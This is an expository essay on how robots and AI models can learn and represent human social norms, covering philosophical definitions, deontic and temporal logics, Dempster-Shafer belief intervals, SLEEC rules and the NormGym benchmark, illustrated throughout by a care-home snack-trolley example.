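# How robots can learn human social norms and credibly signal their trustworthiness

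## What a social norm is, and what it takes for a robot to have one

Social norms are the informal rules of a group, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation and how loudly to talk. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020), they influence behaviour whether or not anyone has codified them. Robots have begun to work among people who live by such rules. Olson (2025), in *A Formal Theory of Norms*, mentions medical robots that deliver medicines and lab samples, but says that artificial agents still lack social competence. A voice assistant, for example, lacks both the rule against announcing the weather forecast while its owner sleeps and the reason for that rule. Researchers study how a robot could learn the rules of the place where it works, and how the people there could tell how far to trust it. Both questions depend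 on what a norm is, which philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists do not fully agree on.

Suppose a robot carries snacks and medicine around a care home. When it brings the snack trolley into the common room at three in the afternoon, the residents line up in an order nobody has written down, with people who use walking frames first and the man who pours the tea last. A new care assistant would learn this order within days by watching and by getting disapproving looks after mistakes. The robot has to do something similar to hand out snacks without upsetting the residents. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) begins with nearly the same scene, including a new staff member, a snack line and a television whose channel people may change only in certain ways. It tests whether an AI model that enters a simulated community can work out a rule that nobody states.

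### The definition, clause by clause

*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) defines a norm as an instruction to perform, or not to perform, an action in a context, provided that enough people in the community follow the instruction and demand that others in the community do too.

"Action" here includes mental acts, omissions and bringing about an outcome, so "don't stare" and "keep the corridor clear" both qualify. The instruction also has a deontic type, meaning that it prescribes, prohibits or permits the action. "Instruction" is a slightly awkward word for a permission, which doesn't tell anyone to do anything. But Malle and colleagues include permissions, and a robot does need to know what it may do as well as what it must.

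Context matters because it can change whether an act is acceptable. Reaching past someone for a biscuit is rude in the snack line but ordinary at a table among friends. The community that shares a norm can also be small, such as one home, one floor, or perhaps only the night shift.

"A sufficient number" sets no exact threshold, which is probably right. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, observes that nearly everyone in a youth gang follows the gang's rules, while the norm of wearing a white wedding dress survives even though many brides don't follow it. People may also differ in how many others they need to see following a norm before they feel bound by it.

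Condition (i) is the norm's prevalence, the share of the community that follows it. Condition (ii) is its normative demand, or how strongly members require one another to follow it. It is mainly the second condition that distinguishes norms from other things.

### Expectations, and the contrast with conventions

Malle and colleagues describe what a community does, while the philosopher Bicchieri starts from what each member believes. A person has empirical expectations when she believes that enough of the relevant group conforms. She has normative expectations when she believes that enough of the group thinks she ought to conform, and may sanction her if she doesn't. On Bicchieri's account, a social norm exists when people hold both expectations and have a conditional preference, meaning that they prefer to conform as long as they hold them. For example, a resident may wait her turn at the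 trolley without liking to wait. If she stopped believing that the others wait, or that they would mind if she didn't, she may well stop waiting her turn.

The two accounts usually pick out the same norms, but they can differ when people misread one another. Suppose every resident is sick of the afternoon news but believes the others insist on it, so everyone keeps quiet and the news stays on. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. For Bicchieri, the rule about the news is still a social norm, because the residents have the relevant expectations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) contains a rival definition, from Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood, which requires that a significant proportion of the group actually hold the supporting attitude and that a significant proportion know this. By that definition, the rule is not a norm. Whether it is one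 under Malle and colleagues' definition depends on whether a "demand" is something people express or something they mean. A robot that only has to avoid upsetting anyone should track the expectations, since a resident who privately hates the news may still glare at whoever switches it off.

Some philosophers think Bicchieri has the order of explanation backwards. Lawless, in *Social Norms and Social Practices*, objects to building norms out of individuals' attitudes and preferences. Kelly and Davis, in *Social Norms and Human Normative Psychology*, prefer to start from the psychological mechanisms people use to handle norms and pass them on. Whoever is right, the expectations account is practical for robot builders because researchers can ask people what they think others do and demand, and already measure both in laboratory experiments.

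The older background theory is David Lewis's 1969 account of convention. It concerns coordination problems, in which people want their actions to match but hardly care which of several ways of matching they settle on. Wikisum's *Lewis*, a set of graduate students' reading notes, summarizes his definition this way: a regularity in a recurring situation is a convention when everyone knows that everyone conforms to it, that everyone expects the others to conform, and that everyone prefers to conform as long as the others do. The stock example is driving on the right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) retells David Hume's example of two men in a rowing boat who fall into a common stroke without any agreement.

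In Bicchieri's terms, a convention needs only the empirical expectations and the conditional preference, so nobody has to demand that others follow it. If one person bows to strangers when everyone else shakes hands, that person looks uncouth, but the others lose almost nothing.

A line for snacks is different, because each resident would do best by going straight to the trolley while the others wait. Bicchieri models such cases as a game between two people and ranks the four outcomes for each person. For the trolley, the ranking is as follows, with one's own outcome first and the other person's second.

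| What the two people do | Without a norm | With a norm of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | second best, second best | best, best |
| I wait, the other pushes in | worst, best | worst, third best |
| I push in, the other waits | best, worst | third best, worst |
| Both push in | third best, third best | second best, second best |

The middle column is a prisoner's dilemma. Each person does better by pushing in, whatever the other does, so both push in and both get their third-best outcome. In the right-hand column, the norm has changed what people prefer, partly because pushing in now brings sanctions. Each person now does best by matching what the other does, so it is stable for both to wait or for both to push in. Which of these happens in a group depends on what its members expect of each other. In Bicchieri's account, a norm therefore turns a conflict of interest into a coordination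 problem. She adds that many norms never solved any problem for the group, and her main example is honour killing.

The order of the care-home line looks like a convention, because a different order might have worked equally well for handing out biscuits. But the residents insist on this one, which makes it a norm. Li and colleagues borrow the name "silly rules" for norms with arbitrary content, and say that people enforce them as seriously as rules that prevent real harm.

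### Things that look like norms

Plenty of coffee drinkers add milk, but hardly anyone insists that others do the same, which makes it a widespread preference under Malle and colleagues' definition. Lining up to order the coffee is a norm, because people expect it of one another. Malle and colleagues also give a harder pair of cases: in hot weather, many bathers eat ice cream and many, often the same people, queue to buy it. An observer who only counts how many people do each cannot tell that queueing is a norm and eating ice cream is a preference.

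A habit can also be widespread without being a social norm. Nearly everyone brushes their teeth in the morning, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on social norms, the practice does not depend on whether people expect others to do the same. Walking upright is even more common, but people do it because of their anatomy.

The opposite error is to conclude that there is no norm because the behaviour isn't seen. The same entry describes the Ik, hunter-gatherers whom the anthropologist Colin Turnbull studied in a 1972 account. When they were starving, they hunted alone so that nobody could claim a share of the catch, and they avoided receiving gifts. A visitor would have seen hardly any sharing, but the norm of sharing explained why they hunted this way.

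Values such as fairness and dignity bear on many actions and settings, while a norm prescribes what to do in one kind of situation. Malle and Scheutz (2015) describe a hierarchy with concrete rules at the bottom (don't eat with your fingers), principles in the middle (be polite to the elderly) and values such as respect at the top. Each level puts the one above it into practice, though the arrangement changes slightly with each new context. Serving people with walking frames first might carry out a principle of sparing the frail a long wait, or it might just be the local custom.

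A state makes laws, and their text specifies whom they bind and the penalties for breaking them, whereas Bicchieri notes that one usually cannot say when or how a social norm began. A rule can be both a law and a social norm, such as which side of the road to drive on. In the care home, written rules largely govern the medicine round but not the snack line, so the robot could read the rules for about half of its job and would have to learn the rest another way.

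Moral norms are the hardest to distinguish from social norms. Bicchieri's test is whether people's allegiance to a norm depends on what others do, as it does for social norms. "I didn't pay my dues because nobody pays" is a passable excuse, but "I hurt him because everyone else was doing it" is not. She grants that the line between the social and the moral may not be sharp. Still, the test matters for a robot that takes its cues from the people around it. Such a robot should drop the rule about who gets biscuits first if the residents stop caring about it, but it should not become rough with a confused resident because the staff have.

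Social norms also differ from physical constraints. If a medicine cabinet is unlocked but only nurses open it, a norm keeps the robot out, and nothing physically stops it from reaching in as a lock would. Li and colleagues build this distinction into their test. Their simulated community lets the newcomer carry out every forbidden move and penalises it afterwards, so that the model being tested cannot infer what is permitted from what is possible.

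### Whether a norm needs sanctions

A sanction is any response that penalizes a violation, from a frown to exclusion from the group. Malle and colleagues deliberately leave sanctions out of their definition of a norm. People demand compliance, so violations often bring criticism or punishment, but one can imagine a community that has never needed either to maintain a particular norm, which would still be a norm. Li and colleagues, by contrast, define a norm as a public classification of behaviour as permissible or impermissible, backed by observable sanctions. They follow Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast, who explain social order through communities that classify conduct and punish the wrong kind.

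Bicchieri takes a middle position on sanctions. In her 2014 definition, others "may" sanction, and her 2006 book gives one version with sanctions and one without. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives two reasons not to rely too heavily on sanctions. People often follow norms even when they are anonymous and have almost no chance of being caught. And a threat of punishment affects a person regardless of what anyone else does, so it cannot by itself distinguish a social norm from, say, an official ban on naked sunbathing.

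The version without sanctions seems the better definition. If everybody in a care home has kept the order of the line for years, nobody has had cause to frown, but it would be strange to say that the norm had lapsed. Malle and colleagues similarly point out that people express disapproval less often in societies with high compliance, which are the societies one would want a robot to learn from. The design of NormGym supports this point, since every round of the simulation includes at least one rule-breaker to give the newcomer something informative to see.

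Hadfield and Weingast are partly right, though, because it is hard to say what a demand would be if nobody would ever respond to a violation, even with a raised eyebrow. Perhaps condition (ii) requires a readiness to sanction, which may go unused for years. On that reading, the two camps largely agree on what a norm is and differ mainly on what counts as evidence of one.

### Behaving, complying and being competent

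A robot could serve the snack line in the right order by accident. Suppose it has no information about norms, but its collision avoidance makes it stop at the head of any row of people and work backwards. On an ordinary afternoon, nobody could tell that it lacks the norm. If the residents stay in their armchairs one day, they all still know the order, but the robot gets it wrong because there is no row. Scheutz and Malle have this kind of problem in mind when they argue that robots need explicit mechanisms for moral competence, in addition to implicit protections such as avoiding collisions and following orders.

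Complying with a norm takes more than representing it. For Malle and colleagues, an agent represents a norm when it knows that enough people follow the instruction and that they demand it of each other. It complies when it also tries to follow the instruction *because* these two conditions hold. A fairly simple test is to change what the residents do and demand, and see whether the robot's behaviour changes too. The same test would work for Bicchieri's conditional preference. A robot that still serves residents with walking frames first, months after the home has dropped the practice, would fail because it is only following a routine.

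Norm competence is broader still. It is the ability to learn norms, represent them, recall the right ones in the right context, apply them and talk about them. Li and colleagues use a similar term, "normative competence", more narrowly to mean inferring the expectations that a community enforces and adjusting one's behaviour to them. Their term doesn't include the ability to account for one's behaviour.

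For Malle and Scheutz it is an important part. In their paper of 2015 they break moral competence into five elements:

1. a system of norms;
2. a moral vocabulary, with words for norms, for violations and for responses to violations;
3. moral cognition and affect, which covers detecting a violation and judging how far someone is to blame for it;
4. moral decision-making and action;
5. moral communication, such as explaining, justifying and apologising.

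The care-home robot would draw on all five if it brought someone's tablets an hour late. It would need a norm that medicine should arrive on time, and words to describe what went wrong. It would have to recognize the delay as a violation, decide whether to finish the round or alert a nurse first, and say something suitable to the person who had waited.

An entity can have some of these elements and lack others, and each can come in degrees, as in children. Malle and Scheutz therefore distinguish moral competence from "moral agency", a notion that tends to involve consciousness and free will. They guess that people will treat a robot as a moral agent, open to blame, once it appears to have a system of norms and at least one other element. In their framework, they list what ordinary people expect of one another and do not try to settle what "true" moral competence is. In a later chapter, *Learning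 How to Behave*, they rate the moral competence of robots at the time as rudimentary at best and consider it impossible to program the whole network of human norms in advance.

### Six properties of human norms

For a robot to have norms in anything like the human sense, its norms should share the main properties of human norms. Malle and colleagues name six of these properties and turn each into a requirement.

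1. *Deontic type.* Norms prescribe, prohibit or permit, and the robot has to store which. The type makes a difference to planning: a prescription gives the robot a goal, a prohibition makes it drop one, and a permission lets it carry on.
2. *Context.* The researchers asked people which prescriptions applied in various everyday scenes, such as a board room or a jogging path. Of the norms that people mentioned, 95% applied to one scene only. A robot must therefore recognise what sort of situation it is in before its norms are any use.
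3. *Prevalence.* For the eight norms that came up most in a scene, prevalence ran from 94% for the top one down to 21% for the eighth. The robot needs an estimate of this share, and its designer will have to supply a starting value.
4. *Graded demand.* English has a scale for prescriptions from "suggested" to "required" and one for prohibitions from "frowned upon" to "forbidden", and people largely agree on the order of the terms. So the robot needs a number, or something like it, for how strong each norm is.
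5. *Conflict.* Sometimes every available action breaks some norm. Since breaking a strong norm costs more than breaking a weak one, the robot can use the strength of demand to choose.
6. *Structure.* The norms for a scene seem to form a network, with strong or widely shared ones at the core and weaker ones around the edge. The norms that people thought of first were also the more prevalent ones.

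Prevalence and demand should have separate entries because one can change without the other. When a community changes, people may keep insisting on a norm that fewer of them follow. In the care home, for example, older residents might still demand that people dress for dinner long after most have stopped. Other norms are so convenient that everyone follows them and nobody needs to insist.

Malle and colleagues call the research behind these figures initial or preliminary and report no sample sizes. The paper refers to the prevalence numbers as agreement rates, which suggests that they count the people who came up with a given norm when shown a scene, rather than the share of a community that follows it. For example, people shown a library may not think to mention "wear clothes", but they presumably still follow that norm. The 95% figure also depends on how specifically a norm is worded, since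 "be quiet in the library" belongs to one scene but "be considerate" would turn up everywhere. The general lesson about context probably survives these problems, but the percentages aren't reliable enough to program into a robot.

### Does the robot need to have the norms, or only to act on them?

The account above describes people, but Malle and colleagues say that a robot also needs norms stored as norms. Machines can learn to behave acceptably by copying people, or from rewards and penalties, without anything inside them that corresponds to "people with walking frames go first", but they argue that this is not enough. Their argument has roughly the following steps.

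1. Methods that learn from observed behaviour or from sanctions alone yield a way of acting that matches human patterns, and no representation of a norm.
2. A robot that has learned in this way can report only that an action came out as the best one. It cannot say what the action was best for.
3. The standard behind "best" might be a norm, but it might equally be a desire, a habit or a convenient movement, and the robot has no means of telling which.
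4. Such a robot cannot recognise a conflict between norms either, because it has no norms on record to find in conflict.
5. People who work with robots will need them to explain surprising behaviour and to discuss what should give way when norms collide.
6. So a robot that works among people needs explicit representations of norms.

An obvious reply is that a robot only needs to behave well. The residents want their biscuits in the right order and their tablets on time, and a robot that managed both for ten years would have few critics. People also follow most norms mindlessly, according to Bicchieri, by learning a default rule and applying it without deliberating. Many would say "you just do" if asked why one stands in line, and couldn't give a better reason.

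The reply is strong for a robot with one fixed job in one unchanging room. It weakens as soon as the situation varies, because whether the robot keeps behaving well then depends on what produced its good behaviour. Li and colleagues tested models on new floor plans, scoring each by the share of test rounds in which it finished its errand without violating the norm. They trained two versions of reinforcement-learning agents, which learn from rewards and penalties and hold no statement of the norm, separately on each norm for a million steps. The two versions scored 8.0% and 12.7% on the floor plan they had trained on, and both fell to 2.0% on a new one. The best language model in the test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, had to keep writing down its current belief about the norm and act on it. It scored 55.3% on the familiar floor plan and 51.3% on the new one. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 44.0%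 when it had to work out the norm for itself and 90.7% when the researchers told it the norm.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of explicit norms, because language models bring a lot of general knowledge with them and the reinforcement learners mostly failed at the errands once penalties applied. The two scores of GPT-5.6 Sol make a fairer comparison, since they come from the same model in the same rooms. Stating the norm correctly about doubled the model's rate of good behaviour. Even when given the norm, however, it went wrong in roughly one round in ten, so having an explicit norm does not guarantee that a model will act on it.

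Some of the premises have held up better than others since 2019. Malle and colleagues were writing about systems that could not put what they had learned into words, but language models can. The third premise has also weakened. Li and colleagues took the eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had mastered perfectly and gave everyone else in the simulated community an extra habit, unrelated to the norm and never sanctioned. The model never mistook the habit for the norm, but it kept its perfect score in only six of the eight cases. So a system can sometimes tell a norm from a habit without being given a special store of norms.

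Steps 4 and 5 are more convincing. If a daughter asks why her mother, who was standing nearest to the trolley, got her biscuit last, "That action had the highest score" does not answer her question, however well the robot has behaved. She also can't argue with that answer, or teach the robot that the rule has an exception for people with diabetes, unless the robot contains something her correction could change. The argument does not show that this has to be a formula in a logic. In NormGym it was a belief written in ordinary English, which the researchers gave back to the model before each test.

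## How norms can be represented formally

In NormGym, models wrote their beliefs about norms as English sentences, which people can read easily. But a program cannot easily work out what such a sentence implies, whether it conflicts with another, or how strongly the community holds to the norm. Logicians, psychologists and roboticists have therefore proposed stricter notations. None of these notations captures all six properties of human norms that Malle and colleagues list.

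The classical notation is deontic logic, which adds an operator for "ought" to ordinary logic. O(p) means that p ought to be the case. p is forbidden when O(¬p) holds, where ¬ means "not", and permitted when it is not forbidden. In the standard version, if it ought to be that p implies q, and p ought to be the case, then q ought to be the case too. The standard version also holds that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.

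Norms depend on context, so the natural way to write one is C → O(A), which means that action A is obligatory if context C holds. But the arrow stands for material implication, which is false only when C is true and O(A) is false. The formula is therefore true whenever C is false. For example, when there is no snack round, the conditional "if there is a snack round, the robot ought to throw biscuits at the residents" is true. A robot that treated every true conditional as a norm would accept many absurd ones.

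### When the tablets are late

A worse problem appears when somebody breaks a norm. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm raised it in 1963, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains it with a broken promise. It can also arise on a medicine round, where the robot must bring a resident her tablets by eight and page the night nurse if they are late, but not if they are on time. Here t stands for "the robot brings the tablets by eight" and n for "the robot pages the nurse".

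1. The robot ought to bring the tablets by eight: O(t).
2. It ought to be that if the robot brings them by eight, it does not page the nurse: O(t → ¬n).
3. If the robot does not bring them by eight, it ought to page the nurse: ¬t → O(n).
4. The robot does not bring them by eight: ¬t.

The third sentence is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies only when another obligation has been violated. A care manager could include the first three sentences in one set of instructions without contradicting herself, and the fourth describes an ordinary failure. But sentences 1 and 2 together imply O(¬n), meaning that the robot ought not to page the nurse, while sentences 3 and 4 imply O(n), meaning that it ought to page the nurse. Standard deontic logic does not allow both obligations to hold.

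One could drop the principle that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden, but the two clashing obligations would remain. In logics of this family, a single clash makes everything both obligatory and forbidden. It also follows that the robot ought both to bring the tablets on time and to page the nurse to say they are late, which nobody intended.

Moving the arrow does not help either. If sentence 2 becomes t → O(¬n), it follows from the fact that the tablets are late alone, as does t → O(anything). If sentence 3 becomes O(¬t → n), it follows from sentence 1 alone, as does "it ought to be that if the tablets are late, the robot flushes them down the toilet".

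Malle and colleagues therefore prefer to write a norm as D(A, C), a direct relation between an action and a context, where D is the deontic type. Logicians use a similar two-place operator, O(B/A). In Carmo and Jones's version, as described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it means that B is obligatory whenever A is a fixed fact, provided B is possible. The nurse's instructions become O(¬n/t) and O(n/¬t), and no contradiction follows. Once it is settled that the tablets will be late, the robot has an actual obligation to page her. It also keeps its ideal obligation to be on time and not page, so it can recognise the violation and apologise.

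The encyclopedia article objects that "ought" does not seem to have two meanings, and that Carmo and Jones leave it unclear which kind of obligation should guide action. It suggests that there is only one ordinary kind, with different obligations applying at different times. That seems the better reading for a robot that can tell the time, which should aim for eight o'clock while it can still meet that deadline and page the nurse once it can't. The notation D(A, C) avoids the contradiction partly because it has no rules of inference, which the robot's builder still has to supply.

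### How strong a norm is

Deontic logic cannot express that pushing a resident over is worse than reaching past her for a biscuit. To add degrees, Malle and colleagues let D take a value from 0 (prohibited) through 0.5 (optional) to 1 (prescribed). This makes sense only if people think of norms in degrees. Malle tested this in *Graded Representations of Norm Strength* (2020) by asking English speakers, recruited online, to order or rate words such as "expected" and "forbidden" by strength. Agreement in the table is the average correlation between one person's answers and the group's, where 1 would be perfect. The figures in brackets leave out people whose answers correlated negatively with the group's.

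| Study | People | Task | Agreement on prescriptions | Agreement on prohibitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 recruited | rank 23 words | 0.60 (0.69) | 0.76 (0.88) |
| 2 | 393 analysed | rate 10 to 13 words from 1 to 10 | 0.75 (0.80) | 0.75 (0.87) |
| 3 | 202 recruited | rate 12 or 13 words from 1 to 11 | 0.57 (0.73) | 0.68 (0.71) |
| 4 | 201 recruited | rank, then rate, 8 words | 0.74 to 0.83 across both types and tasks | (same range) |

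The order of the words hardly depended on the method. Average ranks in the first study and average ratings in the second correlated at 0.98. Words that appeared in both of the second study's lists got nearly the same rating in each, regardless of the other words in the list.

Malle chose words whose 95% confidence intervals did not overlap in the fourth study, which gave five levels of prescription and five of prohibition. On the 11-point scale, the prescriptions run from "suggested" (5.4) through "encouraged" (6.3), "called for" (7.3) and "expected" (8.9) to "required" (10.3). The prohibitions run from "frowned upon" (4.3) through "objectionable" (5.9), "unacceptable" (7.3) and "barred" (9.5) to "forbidden" (10.6). The words for permission are not quite neutral, since people heard "tolerated" as leaning towards prohibition and "permitted" as leaning towards encouragement.

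Malle admits that the task itself suggests to people that the words have an order. He replies, convincingly, that people would not agree on the order if the words were synonyms. Excluding the people who disagreed with the group raises agreement, but it was already substantial before that. The larger limitation is that people judged the words without any actions attached. Malle does not know whether an "unacceptable" harm is always worse than an "objectionable" one, or whether the steps between levels are equal. If a designer assumed equal steps and converted the ratings linearly to a scale from 0 to 1, "expected" would be about 0.89 and "frowned upon" about 0.34. The order of these values is probably reliable, but the second decimal is not meaningful.

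A single number is also ambiguous in the middle of its range. A value of 0.5 could mean that none of the residents care whether the robot hums while it works, that half insist on humming and the other half can't stand it, or that the robot has no information about their preferences.

### How good the evidence is

*Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts* (Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, 2017) deals with part of this by giving each norm an interval instead of a single probability. It uses Dempster-Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence. The theory starts from a set of mutually exclusive possibilities, here "the norm holds" and "the norm does not hold". Each source of evidence distributes a total *mass* of 1 over them. Unlike probability, mass can also be assigned to the whole set, when the evidence doesn't show which possibility is true. *Belief* in the norm is the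 mass that directly supports it. *Plausibility* is 1 minus the belief in its opposite, which is all the mass that doesn't count against the norm. The interval runs from belief to plausibility.

Suppose one resident tells the robot that people with walking frames get their snacks first, but she is new and a bit vague. The robot gives 0.6 to the norm and leaves 0.4 uncommitted, so the interval is 0.6 to 1. Another resident says there is no such rule, and the robot gives 0.5 to "no norm" and leaves 0.5 uncommitted. Dempster's original rule for combining two sources multiplies each mass from one by each mass from the other:

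| | Second resident: against, 0.5 | Second resident: uncommitted, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **First resident: for, 0.6** | contradiction, 0.30 | for, 0.30 |
| **First resident: uncommitted, 0.4** | against, 0.20 | uncommitted, 0.20 |

The rule discards the contradictory 0.30 and divides the other masses by 0.7 so that they add up to 1 again. After rounding, that leaves 0.43 for the norm, 0.29 against it and 0.29 uncommitted. The interval runs from the belief, 0.43, to the plausibility, 1 − 0.29 = 0.71.

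A robot that stored only one probability might store the middle of the interval, 0.57. It might store the same number after asking two hundred residents, of whom 57% confirmed the rule. In the first case the robot should ask a third resident, because the answer could change its conclusion, whereas another answer after two hundred would make almost no difference. The interval distinguishes these cases, and it runs from 0 to 1 when the robot has no evidence.

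The interval also doesn't show that the two residents contradicted each other, because a single hesitant resident could have produced the same three masses that remain after the division. To notice a dispute, the robot has to record the discarded 0.30.

For learning, Sarathy and colleagues take a weighted average of the old interval and the one that a new observation supports, instead of using Dempster's rule, partly to cope better with conflicting evidence. If the old interval has nine times the weight of the new one, an observation that counts fully against a norm would only move its interval from 0.6–1 to 0.54–0.9.

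Such an interval measures the evidence for a norm. In their library example, the interval 0.3 to 0.6 for "talking is forbidden" means that the robot has weak and mixed evidence for a prohibition, not that talking is mildly forbidden. A robot can be certain of a weak norm, such as not humming, and unsure of a strong one, such as never waking a particular resident for her tablets, so it needs separate entries for strength and evidence.

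The same kind of interval works for other social rules. *Dempster-Shafer Theoretic Learning of Indirect Speech Act Comprehension Norms* (Wen, Siddiqui and Williams, 2020) applies it to polite, indirect requests, which a care-home robot would hear often. In the paper's made-up example, a customer tells a waiter "I could use some water", and the interpretation that she wants him to fetch some gets an interval of 0.9 to 1. The same interpretation gets only 0.35 to 0.65 when the remark is made between two people exercising at a gym.

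### Whether the width can stand for prevalence

A robot also needs to store a norm's prevalence. Malle and colleagues mention a 2018 proposal by Malle to avoid a separate entry for prevalence by treating it as the uncertainty around the estimate of demand. A widely followed norm would have a narrow interval, and a rarely followed one a wide interval.

This does not work well with belief intervals. Sarathy and colleagues simulated a robot that moved from a library into a boardroom and learned from people's answers what was permitted in each. For the ten norms on which it had data, the share of people who called the action permitted ranged from 32% to 100%, but the width of the intervals stayed between 0.36 and 0.38. The position of the interval changed with people's answers, from 0.21–0.57 for walking around in the boardroom to 0.63–1 for reading in the library.

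A second simulated robot was less sure which room it was in when it was near the door, so it counted what it saw there towards both rooms. This gave it more observations per norm and often narrower intervals. For talking in the library, its interval of 0.57 to 0.78 was narrower than the first robot's but less accurate, since only 42% of people had said that talking was permitted there.

These figures record what people called permitted, not how many people follow a norm, so they test the proposal only indirectly. Malle may also have meant a different kind of interval, one that reflects how much people differ in what they demand. That interval would not measure prevalence either, because people can agree in demanding something that few of them still do, such as dressing for dinner. The robot should therefore store prevalence as a separate number.

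### Norms over a whole plan

"People with walking frames first" concerns the order of several actions, which temporal logic can express directly, unlike the notations above. Its formulas describe a whole sequence of states, using operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The snack norm becomes "the robot serves nobody else *until* everyone with a walking frame has a snack". A planner can check whether each candidate plan satisfies the formula.

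Malle and colleagues describe an algorithm by Kasenberg and Scheutz for a robot whose actions have uncertain results. The robot's norms are temporal formulas, and it plans its actions to make them true. When it can't satisfy them all, it minimises the total penalty for violations. The penalty grows with the strength of the norm and the length of the violation, so blocking the corridor with a trolley for an hour carries a larger penalty than blocking it for ten seconds.

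A temporal logic formula applies exactly as written. If a resident with a walking frame doesn't want a snack, the formula above never lets the robot serve anyone else, so the programmer has to write "has a snack or has declined one". The formula also doesn't express obligation. It describes acceptable plans, and would look the same if it represented the robot's goal or somebody's habit. The norm's strength has to be added separately, as a weight, and nothing in the formula refers to the people who demand that the norm be followed.

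### Roles and institutions

A norm about "people with walking frames" should still apply when the residents change. In *Norms, Institutions, and Robots*, Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2018) separate abstract rules from the people and objects they apply to. They define an institution as a set of roles, actions and artifacts (the objects that matter), together with the norms that connect them. In football, for example, goalkeeper is a role, defending is an action, the ball is an artifact, and one norm is that the goalkeeper must defend the goal. A *grounding* then links the institution to a real place, where a particular child might count as the goalkeeper and two trees as the goalposts.

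Each norm is defined by the set of possible courses of events that satisfy it. In one example, a small robot gives a woman cash and she gives it a battery, which satisfies every norm of trading. If she hands back the cash instead, the software can detect that this was not a trade, because the robot received something other than the goods. Tomic and colleagues also had two robots play a chasing game on lettered floor tiles. To let a child take over from one of the robots, they only had to change the grounding.

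With this approach, a chain of care homes could write the snack rules once and assign the roles separately in each building. The framework also checks that whoever gets a role can do what it requires, which would stop someone from giving the medicine round to a robot that can't open the cabinet.

In the 2018 version, however, each agent can have only one role. If the man who pours the tea also uses a walking frame, he needs two roles in the snack line, one that puts him first and one that puts him last. The basic definition of "before" compares only the order of behaviours, not whom they serve, so the snack norm would need a more detailed definition, which the framework allows. Norms also have no degrees. Tomic and colleagues left overlapping institutions, such as a game played inside a school with its own rules, to later work. A care home has many such overlaps, such as fire rules that still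 apply during snack time.

### Rules with exceptions

Much of the recent work on care robots uses SLEEC rules, named for the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms they cover. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes how lawyers, ethicists, engineers and users can write these rules together. A rule has the form "*when* this happens, *then* do that", often with a time limit, followed by any number of "*unless*" clauses that replace or cancel the response. If the conditions of several "unless" clauses hold at once, the last of those clauses takes priority (see also *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, 2026).

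Their example is a robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. One rule requires it to call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Another requires a call within four minutes when someone is lying on the floor, unless the person does not assent, in which case the robot must not call for several minutes. Both look reasonable, but software for checking rules found two faults:

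- If a person falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm then goes off, the second rule blocks the call that the first one requires.
- An unconscious person cannot assent, so the robot would never call for help for the person who needs it most.

Calinescu and colleagues cut the ban on calling to one minute, which leaves time to respond to the alarm, and limit it to people who are responsive. The second repair requires engineers to add a way for the robot to tell whether someone is responsive, for instance by asking "Are you okay?" and looking for a reaction.

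The researchers can also check a model of the robot's design against the rules. In one design, the robot finished its current task before dealing with an emergency. The software produced a sequence of events in which the person fell while the robot was fetching ingredients, and the robot called for help too late.

Some tools for this kind of checking compare rules in pairs, while *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso et al., 2025) presents one that checks a set of rules. Earlier researchers had tried out its components in nine case studies. Such checking is probably the strongest argument for SLEEC rules, because the people who write a rule for fallen residents are unlikely to be thinking about smoke alarms.

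SLEEC rules also avoid Chisholm's problem with the late tablets. An event triggers the instruction "When the tablets are late, then page the nurse", so the robot never has to derive one "ought" from another. However, every rule is equally binding unless an exception overrides it. In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, Assadi and Inverardi (2026) propose adding degrees with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. The rules also record what a group of stakeholders agreed on rather than what a community does or demands. Calinescu and colleagues admit that nobody knows when a set of "unless" clauses is complete.

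All the formal notations depend on someone connecting their terms to what the robot can sense and do. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026), which uses symbolic legal rules to constrain a robot's plans, treats this as a central difficulty. In one of its examples, the robot may push a cube into the forbidden square even though the rule and the reasoning are correct, because its predictive model showed the cube coming to rest in a legal one.

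### Rules in plain language

In 2009, roboticists dismissed Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics because "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) quote this remark in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* to show that this has changed, since a multimodal model can now take rules in English directly. Their robot constitution is a list of such rules that the developer places before every request to the model. The model can then report whether a proposed action violates a rule, which one, and what to do instead.

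The Google DeepMind researchers had models write most of the constitutions. They began with photographs of ordinary homes and offices. An image model added something dangerous, such as a small child next to the robot, and a language model wrote rules to prevent harm in the new scene. One constitution condenses 765 of these rules into 306 lines, while another has 18 rules.

A language model can find exceptions to a rule by generating a case in which the rule goes wrong, amending the rule to cover it, and repeating this until it finds no more cases. For example, Asimov's ban on injuring humans would stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, so the amendment allows actions that minimise harm. The checks on SLEEC rules have the same purpose, but formal checking software can only consider situations that the rules' vocabulary can describe, whereas a language model can generate a case about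 surgery from a rule that mentions only injury. However, the model's failure to find more bad cases does not prove that none remain. Sermanet and colleagues found that the rules tended to become general and wordy after ten rounds.

Written rules can be useful even if a model already has common sense. Common sense varies between models, and the small, fast ones that robots often need may have learned too little about safety. People can also read, debate and change a written constitution.

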